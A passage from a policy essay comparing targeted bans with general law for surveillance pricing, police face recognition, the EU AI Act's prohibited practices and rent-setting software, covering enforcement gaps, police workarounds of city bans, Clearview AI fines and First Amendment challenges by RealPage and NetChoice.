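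Most bans on setting prices from personal data also miss prices assigned at random. For an investigation published in December 2025, Consumer Reports and two partners had nearly 400 people shop for the same basket at the same time on Instacart, a grocery delivery service. They found different prices for the same products from the same store, with differences of up to 23% on some items. If Instacart's software assigned those prices at random, it did not use personal data to choose them, so most of these bans would not cover the pricing experiment that did so much to publicize the issue. Shoppers would need Instacart's records to find out whether the prices were random, and tenants have the same difficulty with rent software.

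### Who pays more and who pays less

Experts disagree about whether Seattle's ban will save shoppers money, according to GeekWire's *Seattle weighs ban on surveillance pricing at grocery stores*. An invented example shows how it could. A bag of coffee costs a store $4. One shopper would pay up to $10 for it, and three others would pay up to $6 each. If the store has to charge everyone the same price, it chooses $6 and makes $8 in profit, because at $10 it would sell only one bag and make $6. With personal prices, it charges the first shopper $10 and the others $6, and makes $12. The first shopper pays $4 more than under the single price, and the others pay the same.

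If two of the shoppers who would pay $6 leave, the best single price becomes $10, and the remaining $6 shopper goes without coffee. Personal pricing lets him buy a bag for $6 without raising the other shopper's price. A ban would therefore help shoppers in the first case but hurt one in the second.

In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023), the economists Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra tested personal pricing on customers of ZipRecruiter, a website where employers advertise jobs. The site first offered new business customers random prices. The economists used the responses to train a model that predicted how different customers would react to a price, then tested the resulting personal prices in a second experiment. They estimated that personal prices would raise profits by 19% compared with the best single price. More than 60% of customers would benefit, but their total gains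 would be smaller than the losses of those who paid more.

This is better evidence than either side's slogans, but employers buying job advertisements are not much like families buying food. Grocery stores may compete harder for each customer, in which case personal offers could push prices down. But a shopper willing to pay more is not always richer, since she may be ill or have no car.

The Instacart investigation is less useful for this question. Consumer Reports calculated that the price differences could cost a family more than $1,200 a year, but a family that saw a random mixture of high and low prices would lose far less than one that always saw the high ones. The investigation showed that shoppers saw different prices, but not what the average shopper would have paid without the tests.

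In the break-even calculation, *e* includes the lower prices that shoppers lose under a ban. The exemptions reduce *e* by keeping most ordinary discounts legal, but each one also gives sellers another way to charge the woman with the flu more. Some supporters would want a ban even if the average shopper gained nothing. George Slover of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, objects that shoppers are losing the advantage of anonymity when a store sets its prices.

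### Disclosure as a lighter measure

New York State already has a milder law, the Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, which requires a business to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. The law survived a free-speech challenge by the National Retail Federation (Loeb & Loeb, *One Fair Price Act*, 2026). The bill awaiting the governor's decision would replace disclosure with "an outright ban" on such prices (WSGR Data Advisor, *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing*, 2026).

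A disclosure rule does much less damage than a ban when it covers harmless conduct. A store can keep a personal discount that helps students as long as it adds a notice. Lawmakers also don't have to decide which personal prices are harmful before anyone has good evidence. If a store uses personal data without the notice, an official has to prove only that it did so, without having to analyze the economic effects.

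But the woman with the flu would not learn from the notice that her neighbor pays $5, or even whether her own price is high or low. She could shop elsewhere, but the app targeted her because she was unlikely to. If every store used the same notice, she would probably stop reading it. Disclosure is more useful to journalists and regulators, who can use the notices to find companies to investigate. New York's bill would keep some of this benefit by requiring businesses to disclose automated pricing that does not use personal data, such as the hourly price of ice cream.

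### Substitution and spillover

Substitution happens when a ban names one technique and firms move to another with a similar effect. Instacart is only a partial example, because it was responding to publicity rather than a ban. Soon after the investigation, it announced an end to its tests of different item prices, but told Consumer Reports that stores and food brands could still use its platform to test different promotions and discounts on customers. If the list price is high enough, a discount test can produce the same range of final prices.

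A company could also charge everyone the same prices but change which products each person sees first. The app might show the woman with the flu a $6 brand of soup first and put the $5 brand on the third page. A ban on personal prices would not apply, but she would probably still spend the extra dollar.

New Jersey also acted in advance on one possible substitute, electronic shelf labels, which let a store change its prices in seconds. It put a one-year moratorium on new labels and ordered a study of how they affect surveillance pricing. The moratorium begins on February 1, 2027, six months before the pricing ban. Stores may keep and repair the labels they already have. The moratorium is broader than it needs to be, because many stores want the labels only to save employees from replacing paper ones, but the harm is small if the study is ready on time and the pause ends on schedule.

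Spillover works in the other direction when one place's law leads firms to change what they do elsewhere. Grace Gedye, an analyst at Consumer Reports, told Smalley that companies forced to change their pricing for New York City might do the same for the whole country. The city has more than eight million people, so few national retailers can ignore it, and some will prefer to run a single system. A company that stops using personal data to set prices in New York would also have to explain to customers in other states why it still uses theirs.

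I expect less of this than Gedye hopes for, because pricing software already handles local taxes and costs, and switching off one feature for New York addresses may be easy.

Spillover can also do harm. For example, if a chain cancels its personal coupons everywhere because of one city's law, shoppers in other cities lose discounts that their own lawmakers have not banned.

General law isn't limited to a list of industries or practices. The FTC can put the same questions to an airline, a ride-hailing company and a supermarket, and it could challenge a misleading discount or a hidden ranking of soups as readily as a personal price. Three of the laws in the table don't cover airlines or ride-hailing companies. But the FTC's broad authority does little for the woman with the flu until a court or agency decides that an honestly displayed personal price is unfair. Since October 1, 2026, a Maryland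 law has covered the price a shopper there is charged for soup, though not for tissues.

Lawmakers can combine the two approaches in one text. New Jersey's act describes surveillance pricing in detail and then adds "any other" strategy that varies prices using personal data, so it still applies if a store replaces its algorithm with a spreadsheet. The broader wording creates uncertainty for small shop owners, which legislators could reduce by exempting small stores, as Seattle's bill did.

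## Who enforces a ban: face recognition and the EU AI Act

From August 2027, New Jersey shoppers can sue a store that uses their personal data to set their prices. Maryland already has a similar law, but only state officials can enforce it, and they will never hear about most violations. Either law works only if someone has the power to act, can find out that a store is using software to set prices this way, has evidence that will satisfy a judge, and can collect a penalty. An agency applying general law needs the same things.

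Face recognition has the longest record of enforcement. Some American cities have banned their police from using it since 2019, while a British protester, several European regulators and residents of Illinois have challenged its use under other laws.

### Bans on police use in American cities

San Francisco was the first major American city to ban its police and other departments from using face recognition. Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police* counts roughly 18 city bans by the end of 2020 and five more in 2021, before the movement stalled. In May 2024, a trade group counted bans in 21 cities or counties and the state of Vermont, according to MacMillan's (2024) Washington Post investigation.

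Many of the bans came out of the 2020 protests over police racism. Austin passed its ban that June, in a resolution that also limited tear gas and chokeholds. A federal study had found in 2019 that face recognition software was less accurate for people of color. By the time MacMillan wrote, at least seven innocent Americans, six of them Black, had sued over wrongful arrests to which the software contributed.

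The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that supports face recognition bans, compared 17 of them in about 2022. Some let city employees unlock their work phones with their faces, or let the city use face locks on restricted buildings. Others allow software that finds and blurs faces in a video before the city releases it. These exemptions do little harm to anyone the police might be looking for.

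The most important exemption is for searches run by other agencies. If a ban covers only the use of the technology, a detective may not violate it by emailing a photograph to a colleague in the next town, who can run the search for her. Berkeley's ordinance closes this gap by also forbidding city staff to request or use information from face recognition, whoever ran the search. Pittsburgh's ordinance exempts technology that another government body operates. Ricky Burgess, a council member who voted for the Pittsburgh ban under protest, called it "window dressing" because the city's police could still use face recognition through the state.

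EFF found that 12 of the 17 bans had no exemption for matches made by others, but officials don't always read the bans that way. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* (2021) also looked at 17 bans, and officials in six of the cities said police could still get results from outside. In Northampton, Massachusetts, the police chief thought her officers could use matches from other agencies and from businesses. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) replied that the ordinance forbids officers to spend any working time on face recognition and has no exceptions. A court could settle this quickly, but someone would have to bring the case.

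### What the police did after the bans

Austin's council had tried to prevent such workarounds. Its resolution covers both face recognition and "information obtained" from it, except in cases of imminent danger that the city manager has approved. MacMillan found that Austin officers nevertheless received the results of at least 13 searches from the police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles away. The officers had requested at least six of the searches by email. Leander subscribed to Clearview AI, an American company that has collected billions of pictures of faces from the web.

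San Francisco's police asked outside agencies for at least five searches, none of which found a match. Their spokesman conceded that the requests violated the ordinance, but the city imposed no consequences on the department. Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use* reports six admitted violations, most of which the police blamed on two officers.

These figures are minimums. San Francisco's came from an annual surveillance report that the police have to give the city's supervisors, and Austin's came from public records requests and confidential sources. Police can usually keep a search secret because they treat a match as a lead and not as evidence, so prosecutors in most places don't have to tell the defendant about it. As a result, the defendant, who has the best reason to complain, usually doesn't learn of the search.

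Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's former district attorney, told MacMillan that the police also got around the ban less openly, by sending other agencies a flier with a suspect's picture and waiting for one of them to run a search unasked. The police spokesman called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory". In 2020 a regional intelligence center did run a search on a picture from a San Francisco bulletin and sent back a name, though the police say officers had already recognized the man.

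The bans had some effect, and San Francisco's seems to have prevented most face recognition searches by its police. New York City's police, who had no ban, reported 9,850 requests for such searches in 2019. San Francisco has about a tenth of New York's population, so at the same rate its police would have made almost 1,000 requests a year, or nearly 4,000 in the four years or so after the ban. Even if they reported only one violation in a hundred, the real number would be about 500, which is a lot of lawbreaking by a police department but far less than 4,000. The comparison is rough, because San Francisco's police might have searched less than New York's even without a ban.

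The New Orleans City Council banned face recognition in December 2020, a month after reporters showed that the police had been using it despite years of denials (The Lens, *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing*). In July 2022, during a surge in violent crime, the council voted 4-2 to let officers request face recognition searches when investigating violent crimes (Police Magazine, 2022). The amended law still prohibited using face recognition as a "surveillance tool".

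The police broke that law too. Project NOLA, a nonprofit with its own camera network, ran live face recognition and alerted officers when a camera spotted someone on the group's list. The ACLU says the alerts stayed secret for two years and played a role in dozens of arrests. The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, paused them in April 2025, as the Washington Post was preparing a story about them, and then asked the council to loosen the rules. Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025) reports that the council put off its decision in September.

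A narrower ban is easier to defend politically, but in New Orleans it was harder to enforce. When officers may use face recognition for some crimes, an auditor who finds a match in a case file can't tell whether the search was allowed without knowing how it came about. The camera network also didn't belong to the city. An advocate at the ACLU of Louisiana told Michigan Public (2025) that the ordinance did not allow live face recognition by an outside organization, while the network's director said he had been open about it from the start.

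The city also could not stop anyone else from receiving the alerts. State police and federal agencies continued to get them after the city's officers had to stop, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash*. Kirkpatrick complained of a "double standard". Her complaint was fair, but it supports a statewide ban as much as it supports her request for looser rules.

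Other places dropped or loosened their bans as crime rose. *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (Dave, 2022) reported that Virginia was ending its ban on local police use after a year, and mentioned increased lobbying by the software's developers. Under the conditions that replaced Virginia's ban, police may not use live surveillance, a match cannot justify a warrant, and misuse can be a crime. The legislator behind the original ban told reporters that companies wanted a model for defeating bans elsewhere, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Cities Are Backing Off Banning Facial Recognition as Crime Rises* (2022). In March 2024, San Francisco voters approved a measure that lets the police fly drones with face recognition, according to SFist's *Report SFPD Skirting SF's Facial Recognition Ban By Just Farming Requests Out* (2024).

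### Who can take the police to court

When a city bans its own police from doing something, it is awkward to choose who should enforce the ban. San Francisco's City Attorney can sue landlords over rent software, but he is very unlikely to sue the police department because he is its lawyer.

Residents have no such conflict, so EFF considers a private right of action the best way to enforce these bans. If lawmakers allow lawsuits only from people whose faces the police searched, few people will be able to sue, because few will know they were searched. Oakland's ordinance treats any violation as an injury and lets "any person" go to court. San Francisco makes the city pay the legal fees of someone who wins, without which few people could afford to sue.

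In July 2024 Secure Justice, a nonprofit that monitors police surveillance, sued over San Francisco's face recognition ban, which the city had adopted five years earlier. The group alleged that the police had violated the ban many times in four years, according to KALW's *A recent lawsuit claims SFPD is violating facial recognition bans* (2024). It could draw on the police department's own admissions.

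Some cities also use sanctions that need no lawsuit. Minneapolis keeps evidence out of court if the police obtained it in violation of the ban, and Brookline, Massachusetts, disciplines employees who break the rules. Excluding evidence gives detectives a personal reason to comply, since they could lose their cases. But defense lawyers have to know about a search before they can object to it, and a search that only produces a name may never appear in the case file. Berkeley's ordinance protects whistleblowers and makes city staff log any face recognition results they receive by accident and disclose them in an annual report.

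Illinois and Texas both regulate private companies' use of biometric data, and their laws allow a rare comparison of private and public enforcement. Both laws generally require a company to inform people and get their consent before it scans their faces. Illinois lets the people affected sue, while Texas leaves enforcement to its attorney general. Facebook users in Illinois sued in 2015 over software that recognized people in photographs, and the company settled for $650 million. Texas brought its first case under its law seven years later, in 2022, and obtained $1.4 billion from Meta, Facebook's owner, in 2024.

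Private lawsuits can also produce absurdly large damages. Illinois sets damages at $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, and in 2023 the state's highest court decided that every scan is a separate violation. White Castle, a hamburger chain whose employees scanned their fingers to see their pay slips, estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. Illinois changed the law in 2024 so that repeated scans of the same person count once. San Francisco's rent ordinance has the same weakness on a smaller scale, because its penalties multiply by apartment and by month.

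### A win in court that did not stop the cameras

Ed Bridges, who lives in Cardiff, had no ban to rely on when he challenged South Wales Police's use of face recognition. The force had been using cameras to scan crowds and compare faces with a list of people it was looking for. Bridges believed the cameras had scanned him twice, once while he was Christmas shopping in 2017 and once at a protest outside an arms fair in 2018. Liberty, a civil liberties group, helped him sue under the European Convention on Human Rights and British data protection and equality law.

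He lost at first. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal decided in his favor on three of his five arguments:

- The rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on the list and where to place the cameras, so the interference with private life had no adequate basis in law.
- The force's written assessment of the risks to privacy was deficient as a result.
- The force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

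Bridges did not have to prove that the software was biased. The judges understood why the manufacturer kept its training data confidential, but held that this did not excuse a public authority from checking for bias. This resembles the Dutch SyRI ruling, in which the government also bore the consequences of a system that nobody could inspect.

Unlike the Dutch court, though, the judges found the scans proportionate, rejecting Bridges' argument because the effect on him was slight and the potential benefits were real. They declared the police's past use of face recognition unlawful but did not forbid them to use it again.

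The police could therefore comply by writing better rules and testing the software. The College of Policing, which sets standards for forces in England and Wales, published national guidance in 2022. The National Physical Laboratory tested the software and found no statistically significant differences in accuracy between demographic groups at the setting the police used. South Wales Police resumed scanning crowds, and London's police expanded their program. The Guardian and Liberty Investigates counted almost 4.7 million faces scanned in 2024, more than twice as many as the year before. In December 2025 the government began consulting on a dedicated law.

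Since Bridges's case, people in Cardiff are less likely to end up on a watchlist because of one officer's whim, and the police have evidence about bias that they lacked in 2017. But if Bridges wanted to walk down the street without a camera checking his face, the case failed. It may even have helped the police, who can now cite the guidance when someone objects. San Francisco's ban had gaps, but it started by prohibiting officers from using face recognition.

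### Clearview AI and fines that nobody collects

European regulators had little trouble deciding that Clearview was breaking the law. The company had copied people's faces from the web without asking them and sold searches of its database, mainly to the police. Data protection authorities in five countries fined it:

| Country | Date | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million |
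| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022, April 2023 | €20 million, then €5.2 million for ignoring the first decision |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million |

The four EU countries' fines add up to €95.7 million. Clearview argues that it has no offices or customers in the EU and that the GDPR does not apply to it. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers in Austria, partly because the regulators had found no way to enforce their decisions. In Britain, a tribunal overturned the fine in 2023, ruling that the regulator had no jurisdiction, but a higher tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025 and sent the case back.

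A ban would have done little to make Clearview pay its fines. The AI Act now forbids building a face recognition database by collecting images indiscriminately, which describes Clearview's business almost exactly. Citing that ban would spare a regulator most of the legal analysis, but regulators have already issued five fines without it. A sixth, under the AI Act, would be no easier to collect, because the company has nothing to seize in Europe.

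Regulators had more success with Clearview's customers. In 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, for using the service unlawfully. The Dutch authority warned that organizations in the Netherlands that used Clearview could expect heavy fines. A police force cannot move abroad to avoid a fine, so the risk of one gives it a reason to cancel its subscription.

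In Illinois, Clearview could be sued. The state's biometric law falls between a ban and general law, because it names a kind of data but lets companies collect it with consent. The ACLU sued Clearview under that law in 2020 and settled in 2022. Clearview agreed to permanently stop giving most private companies and individuals in the United States access to its database, and not to do business in Illinois, including with the police, for five years. Like Rite Aid's settlement with the FTC, this amounts to a ban on one company.

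A separate set of class actions sought money for people across the country whose faces Clearview had taken without asking. Clearview could not afford to pay them, so the parties agreed to an unusual settlement that gave the class a 23% stake in the company, worth about $52 million on paper. The stake could turn into cash if Clearview went public or found a buyer, and class members will get more if its face recognition business does well. A federal judge approved the settlement in March 2025, over objections from more than twenty state attorneys general.

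### Who enforces Article 5

A company that breaks one of the AI Act's bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €700 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so a company with €2 million in turnover could be fined at most €140,000.

Enforcement began on August 2, 2026, a year and a half after companies first had to obey the original eight bans. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* (2026) divides enforcement among three kinds of authority.

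| Enforcer | Systems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Office, part of the Commission | Those that run on the same company's general-purpose model, or that are built into a very large platform or search engine | Grok on X |
| National authorities | Most others | Software that detects anger in call center employees' voices |
| European Data Protection Supervisor | Those that EU institutions use | A system an EU agency uses to rate its staff's moods |

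Under this division, the Commission, which has more lawyers than most national regulators, handles the hardest opponents. Small undressing sites generally fall to the national authorities, unless the owner runs the site on his own general-purpose model. If an operator hides his name and runs someone else's model from outside the EU, his site is a problem for all 27 member states, but no single one has much reason to pursue it.

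National authorities can demand documents, evaluate systems and impose fines (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*, European Parliament research service). Member states had to appoint them by August 2, 2025. Seven months later, the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for eight of the 27 countries. A country without an entry may still have taken some action, but a worker there would have had difficulty finding out whom to call.

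Some countries were not ready when the ban on sexual deepfake tools took effect in December. In Belgium, the telecommunications regulator will probably play the central role alongside sector regulators. According to The Brussels Times, the government had set aside money and told the Commission of its plans, but parliament still had to approve a law appointing the authorities, and nobody had set a date for the vote. The digital minister said that appointing several regulators takes more legal work than appointing one, but Belgium had known about the original bans since 2024.

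The delay matters less for Grok, which the AI Office can pursue whether or not Belgium has a regulator, than for an employee in Antwerp whose boss uses emotion recognition on her. The AI Office takes complaints online, but only about companies it supervises. It also has a confidential tool for whistleblowers, which may be more useful than the fines because people who work for a software company are often the only ones who know that its product does something illegal.

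No authority appears to have announced a decision under Article 5 by early December 2026. The AI Office and the countries that were waiting for their powers have had four months, which is a short time to investigate a company, hear its defense and fine it. The EU's experience with the DSA suggests a first large case could take two years.

There are also reasons to expect few cases at first. The AI Office has told companies that it prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers if talking doesn't work, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It was addressing developers of general-purpose models, whose separate duties carry lower fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates those models had 36 staff when its powers began. In October the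 Commission was criticized for the pace and resources of its enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). By late November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Those inquiries may well compete with the bans for the same few experts.

General law already had enforcers when Clearview and workplace emotion recognition appeared, because every EU country had a data protection authority. These authorities have staff, a procedure for cross-border cases, and years of practice. The AI Act's drafters could have told each of them to enforce the bans from the first day. Instead, they let each government choose the enforcer, which may eventually lead to better expertise but left a gap in enforcement in the meantime.

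### Are bans cheaper to enforce?

Breaches of a ban are easier to prove than breaches of existing law. One email from an Austin detective asking a colleague for a face search is almost enough to prove a breach of the city's resolution. In Bridges, which was brought under existing law, it took two courts and almost two years to establish that a police force had acted unlawfully in scanning crowds, even though it had done so openly.

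But proof is only one part of the cost. What a lawbreaker can expect to pay is roughly

*d* × *w* × *P* × *c*

where *d* is the chance that someone detects the violation, *w* the chance of winning the case, *P* the penalty and *c* the share of it that the authorities can collect. Suppose the penalty is $100,000, the violator can pay all of it, and one violation in a hundred comes to light. If an agency wins 40% of its cases under general law and 90% under a ban, the ban raises the expected penalty from $400 to $900. A company that gains $2,000 from each violation would ignore both. If a duty to keep records of every search raised detection to one in ten, the expected penalty would be $4,000 even under general law. The numbers are invented, but *d* is probably very low for secret police searches, and for Clearview in Europe *c* has been close to zero.

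A ban also makes each case cheaper, so an agency with a fixed budget can bring more of them. This helps only if the agency knows of more violations than it can afford to pursue. San Francisco knew of at least five violations and did not act on any of them.

Some practices are easier to detect than others. Anyone can find an undressing site, because it has to advertise to get customers. Tenants can learn from a vendor's marketing which landlords use its software, even if they can't see how it works in their building. Secret searches and personalized prices leave no trace that the person affected would notice. A ban on either probably needs its own reporting duty, like Berkeley's, to have much effect.

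Supporters of bans can reasonably reply that most organizations obey the law without waiting to be sued. A hospital's lawyers won't approve buying a system that the law forbids by name, however unlikely a fine is. Under a vague standard, they might approve it with conditions. According to The Markup, when Alameda, California, passed its ban, an assistant city manager testified that face recognition might still help in a crime spree that involved the FBI, but that the city would not pay for the technology or seek it directly.

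The lobbying over Portland, Oregon, is better evidence, because companies don't usually lobby over a law they plan to ignore. In 2020 Portland became the first city to ban face recognition in private businesses open to the public, such as shops and restaurants, as well as in city government. Amazon lobbied the city for the first time because of the ban, The Markup reports. A business group asked for exemptions for airlines, banks, hotels, retailers, concert venues and amusement parks. New York City's council has been considering a similar ban, partly because the owner of Madison Square Garden has used face recognition to keep out lawyers whose firms are suing the venue. By August 2026 a majority of the council and the mayor's administration supported the ban (Lane, 2026, *Momentum builds to ban Madison Square Garden's 'surveillance empire'*).

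A ban's effect on purchases is weaker where police can get face recognition without buying it. Officers in New Orleans got alerts from a nonprofit, and officers in Austin got searches as a favor from a suburb that was already paying for Clearview. A ban also has little effect on sellers whose whole business is illegal, such as the undressing sites, because they would lose everything by complying.

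## Constitutional and jurisdictional limits on each route

A company can ask a judge to strike down a ban instead of obeying it, as RealPage has done twice. Berkeley narrowed its ban on rent software to end RealPage's lawsuit, and a federal judge has blocked part of New York State's ban.

A ban that names a technology invites lawsuits to strike it down. The companies that make the technology can tell from the text that the ban applies to them, so they can sue before anyone has enforced it. Companies don't sue to strike down the Sherman Act merely because it might cover software. A company accused under that act argues that it did nothing the act forbids, and if the argument succeeds, the act remains in force for later cases.

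A ban's definition of the algorithm can also cause trouble. New York's definition is easy to match to a product, which helps enforcers. But it is based on recommending rents, so RealPage's lawyers were able to describe the statute as a ban on giving advice.

### Is a recommended rent speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech from government interference. Judges review a law more or less strictly depending on what they think it restricts.

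| Kind of law | What the government must show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regulates business conduct | A rational reason | A fixed price for sandwiches |
| Makes sellers disclose plain facts | A reasonable link to an interest such as preventing deception | New York's notice about prices set from personal data |
| Restricts commercial speech | A reasonable fit with a substantial interest | New York's rent software statute, according to the latest ruling |
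| Restricts speech because of its content | The least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest | California's rule against showing minors how many likes a post has |

In *Expressions Hair Design v. Schneiderman* (2017), the Supreme Court distinguished laws on what a store may charge from laws on how it may describe its prices. A recommended rent is hard to classify under this distinction because it is advice from one business to another, but it may also be how competing landlords end up charging similar rents.

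RealPage's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) argues for the strictest test. It relies on a 2011 case about doctors' prescription data, in which the Supreme Court treated creating and sharing information as speech. RealPage objects that New York's statute applies only to advice about rents and other lease terms, and exempts software that sets rents for affordable housing programs. The company also argues that the statute favors some speakers, because a tenant may ask a chatbot what rent to offer but her landlord may not ask it what to charge.

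One of the bill's sponsors made a damaging concession in the Assembly when he or she said that a small landlord who used ChatGPT to analyze rents on the internet "may fit the profile of price fixing". An individual who violates the statute faces up to four years in prison, and a company faces a fine of up to $1 million.

RealPage also argues against the ban by pointing out that antitrust law already prohibits collusion. Under the strictest test, a government may not restrict speech if a milder measure would work, so the ban looks unnecessary if antitrust law is adequate. Supporters of the ban can answer that agreements are too hard to prove, but RealPage can reply that the ban punishes landlords who never made one.

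In January 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, asked the court to dismiss the case. She argued that RealPage is trying to undermine antitrust enforcement and loosen long-standing limits on commercial speech, according to May (2026), in *RealPage rent-setting ban challenge could erode antitrust laws, New York AG says*. She also argued that pricing algorithms can let landlords charge far more than a competitive market would allow, Multifamily Dive reports.

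There is good precedent for defending New York's statute on rent-setting software against a First Amendment challenge. The First Amendment doesn't protect two gas station owners who fix prices over the phone, even though they are only talking. But those owners have actually made an agreement, while New York's statute treats a landlord as having made one if she knowingly or recklessly follows the software's advice. That makes a violation much easier to prove, but it also weakens the comparison with the phone call.

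On September 29, 2026, as Devlin explains, Judge Valerie Caproni held that the rent recommendations are speech even though software generates them, but only commercial speech. RealPage had argued that they were not commercial speech, but it still won because she thought the provision that forbids landlords to set rents based on such recommendations would probably fail even the less demanding test for commercial speech. Her order is preliminary, and New York has asked her to reconsider it.

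A ban limited to competitors' private data, like San Francisco's, should be easier to defend. It covers the data that makes coordination easier and doesn't affect a landlord who asks ChatGPT about advertised rents.

Devlin thinks the ruling could also threaten laws on prices set from personal data, including the bill on the New York governor's desk, if they restrict pricing recommendations. A law that stops a store from charging the woman with the flu $6 for soup, whatever software suggested that price, looks more like a law that fixes the price of a sandwich. New York's existing disclosure law is safer still, though National Retail Federation's *NRF v. James Appellants brief and special appendix* (2026) argues that the judge who upheld it used too lenient a test.

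### How Berkeley saved its ban

RealPage sued Berkeley on April 2, 2025, about a week after the city council adopted its ban. According to MLex, the city answered that it was regulating economic activity and that any speech the ordinance affected would further antitrust violations. Two weeks later, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley declined to block the ban and asked for more information about the software, according to Bloomberg Law's *RealPage Unlikely to Halt City of Berkeley’s AI Rent Pricing Ban* (2025).

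Berkeley had won the first round of RealPage's lawsuit, but the council suspended the ban to save legal costs and make a settlement possible, as city attorney Brown (2025) explains in *Amendments to Ordinance Prohibiting the Sale or Use of Coordinated Pricing Algorithms*. After talks with RealPage, she proposed a narrower text, which the council approved in November. RealPage dropped the suit with prejudice on January 14, 2026, so it cannot bring the same claims again.

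The changes appear in Brown's marked-up draft and in City of Berkeley's *Ordinance No. 7,992-N.S* (2025).

| Issue | First version | Amended version |
|---|---|---|
| Competitors' data | Rents, vacancies, lease dates and similar data, even if anonymized | The same kinds of data, but only if they are private and less than 90 days old |
| Training a model on that data | No exception | Legal, if the model doesn't use the data when it calculates a recommendation |
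| What the software may not do | Set, recommend or advise on rents | Set or recommend rents |
| Official findings | The software contributed to double-digit rent increases | Reports suggest an impact on rental markets |

The 90-day limit leaves a large gap. If a competitor signs a one-year lease in January, the software may use the private rent from April onward, while the tenant is still paying it. RealPage's settlement with the Justice Department is stricter because it keeps nearly all private competitor data out of the calculation, whatever its age. Berkeley's ban therefore adds few restrictions for RealPage and mainly affects other software companies. Its exception for training also expressly allows the redesign whose legality might be unclear under San Francisco's wording.

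In *RealPage Claims Berkeley Ban on Algorithmic Rent-Setting Violated Its Free Speech*, Nagaram argues that RealPage's lawsuit against Berkeley seems to have discouraged other governments from passing bans. If so, the effect didn't last. Of the fourteen local bans that Morgan Lewis lists, eleven besides Berkeley's have start dates after RealPage sued.

### California's law on "addictive" feeds

California's Senate Bill 976 restricts another named technique. A platform needs a parent's consent to show a minor a feed that selects other users' posts based on the minor's data. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and X, challenged the law before it took effect. A federal appeals court declined to block most of it in September 2025.

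| Provision | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized feeds | Not blocked | NetChoice had not shown how the feeds of all the affected companies work |
| Private accounts by default | Not blocked | The rule applies whatever a post is about, and fits its purpose well enough |
| Hiding the number of likes | Blocked | It restricts a particular message, and the state could have encouraged voluntary filters instead |
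| Age checks from 2027 | Too early to decide | The state had not yet written the detailed rules |

The trial judge had also blocked limits on notifications and a requirement that services publish how many minors use them. California did not appeal those parts of the ruling.

The restriction on feeds survived largely because of how NetChoice challenged it. A challenger can argue that a law is invalid as applied to its own conduct, or that it is invalid on its face, for everyone. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Nelson (2025) explained for the court that a facial challenge succeeds only if the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. NetChoice described only a few big platforms, although the law might also reach sites such as ESPN, Airbnb and chess.com. It also could not simply sue on its members' behalf, because each company's algorithm needed separate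 examination.

A broad law can be harder to strike down on its face than a narrow one, because the challenger has to address more of its applications. RealPage had fewer to address when it challenged New York's statute, which covers one kind of recommendation in one industry.

Nelson outlined a spectrum for judging feeds, on which an algorithm that carries out a company's editorial choices is probably expressive and one that only responds to what users do probably isn't. Meta, TikTok and YouTube then brought their own challenges. On August 5, 2026, the trial judge, Edward Davila, refused to block the feed restrictions (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). He called a personalized feed "merely a mirror" of the user's interests. He reasoned that a platform makes a value judgment when it removes posts about self-harm, but is only predicting what the user will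 watch when it shows cat videos.

That is hard to reconcile with Caproni's ruling, since rent software makes predictions too. One possible difference is that RealPage sends the landlord a message of its own, while a feed arranges other people's messages. But the First Amendment protects newspapers and bookshops, which also arrange other people's messages.

Mackey (2026), writing for EFF in *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights*, makes a different objection, that the law violates the rights of teenagers who want to receive recommended posts. Nelson had pointed out that minors can still search for any post or follow its author. This is a fair answer for a teenager who knows what she is looking for, but a weaker one for a teenager who relies on recommendations to find people like herself.

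NetChoice also argued that the law was too vague. A law is unconstitutionally vague if an ordinary person can't tell what it forbids, or if it gives officials so little guidance that it encourages discriminatory enforcement. The court thought a bare ban on "addictive" algorithms might have been too vague. But the law defines an addictive feed by the data it uses, and a few borderline cases don't make a definition vague.

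Lawmakers will find it difficult to avoid both objections. New York could make its statute look less like a restriction on advice by forbidding "unfair coordination of rents through technology", but landlords would then complain, with some reason, that they can't tell what the phrase means.

### Which level of government may decide

Even if a ban does not violate free speech rights, the body that passed it may have lacked the power to enact it. Some American states give their cities broad authority over local matters, while others allow them only the powers the legislature has granted. In both, state law usually overrides a city law that conflicts with it.

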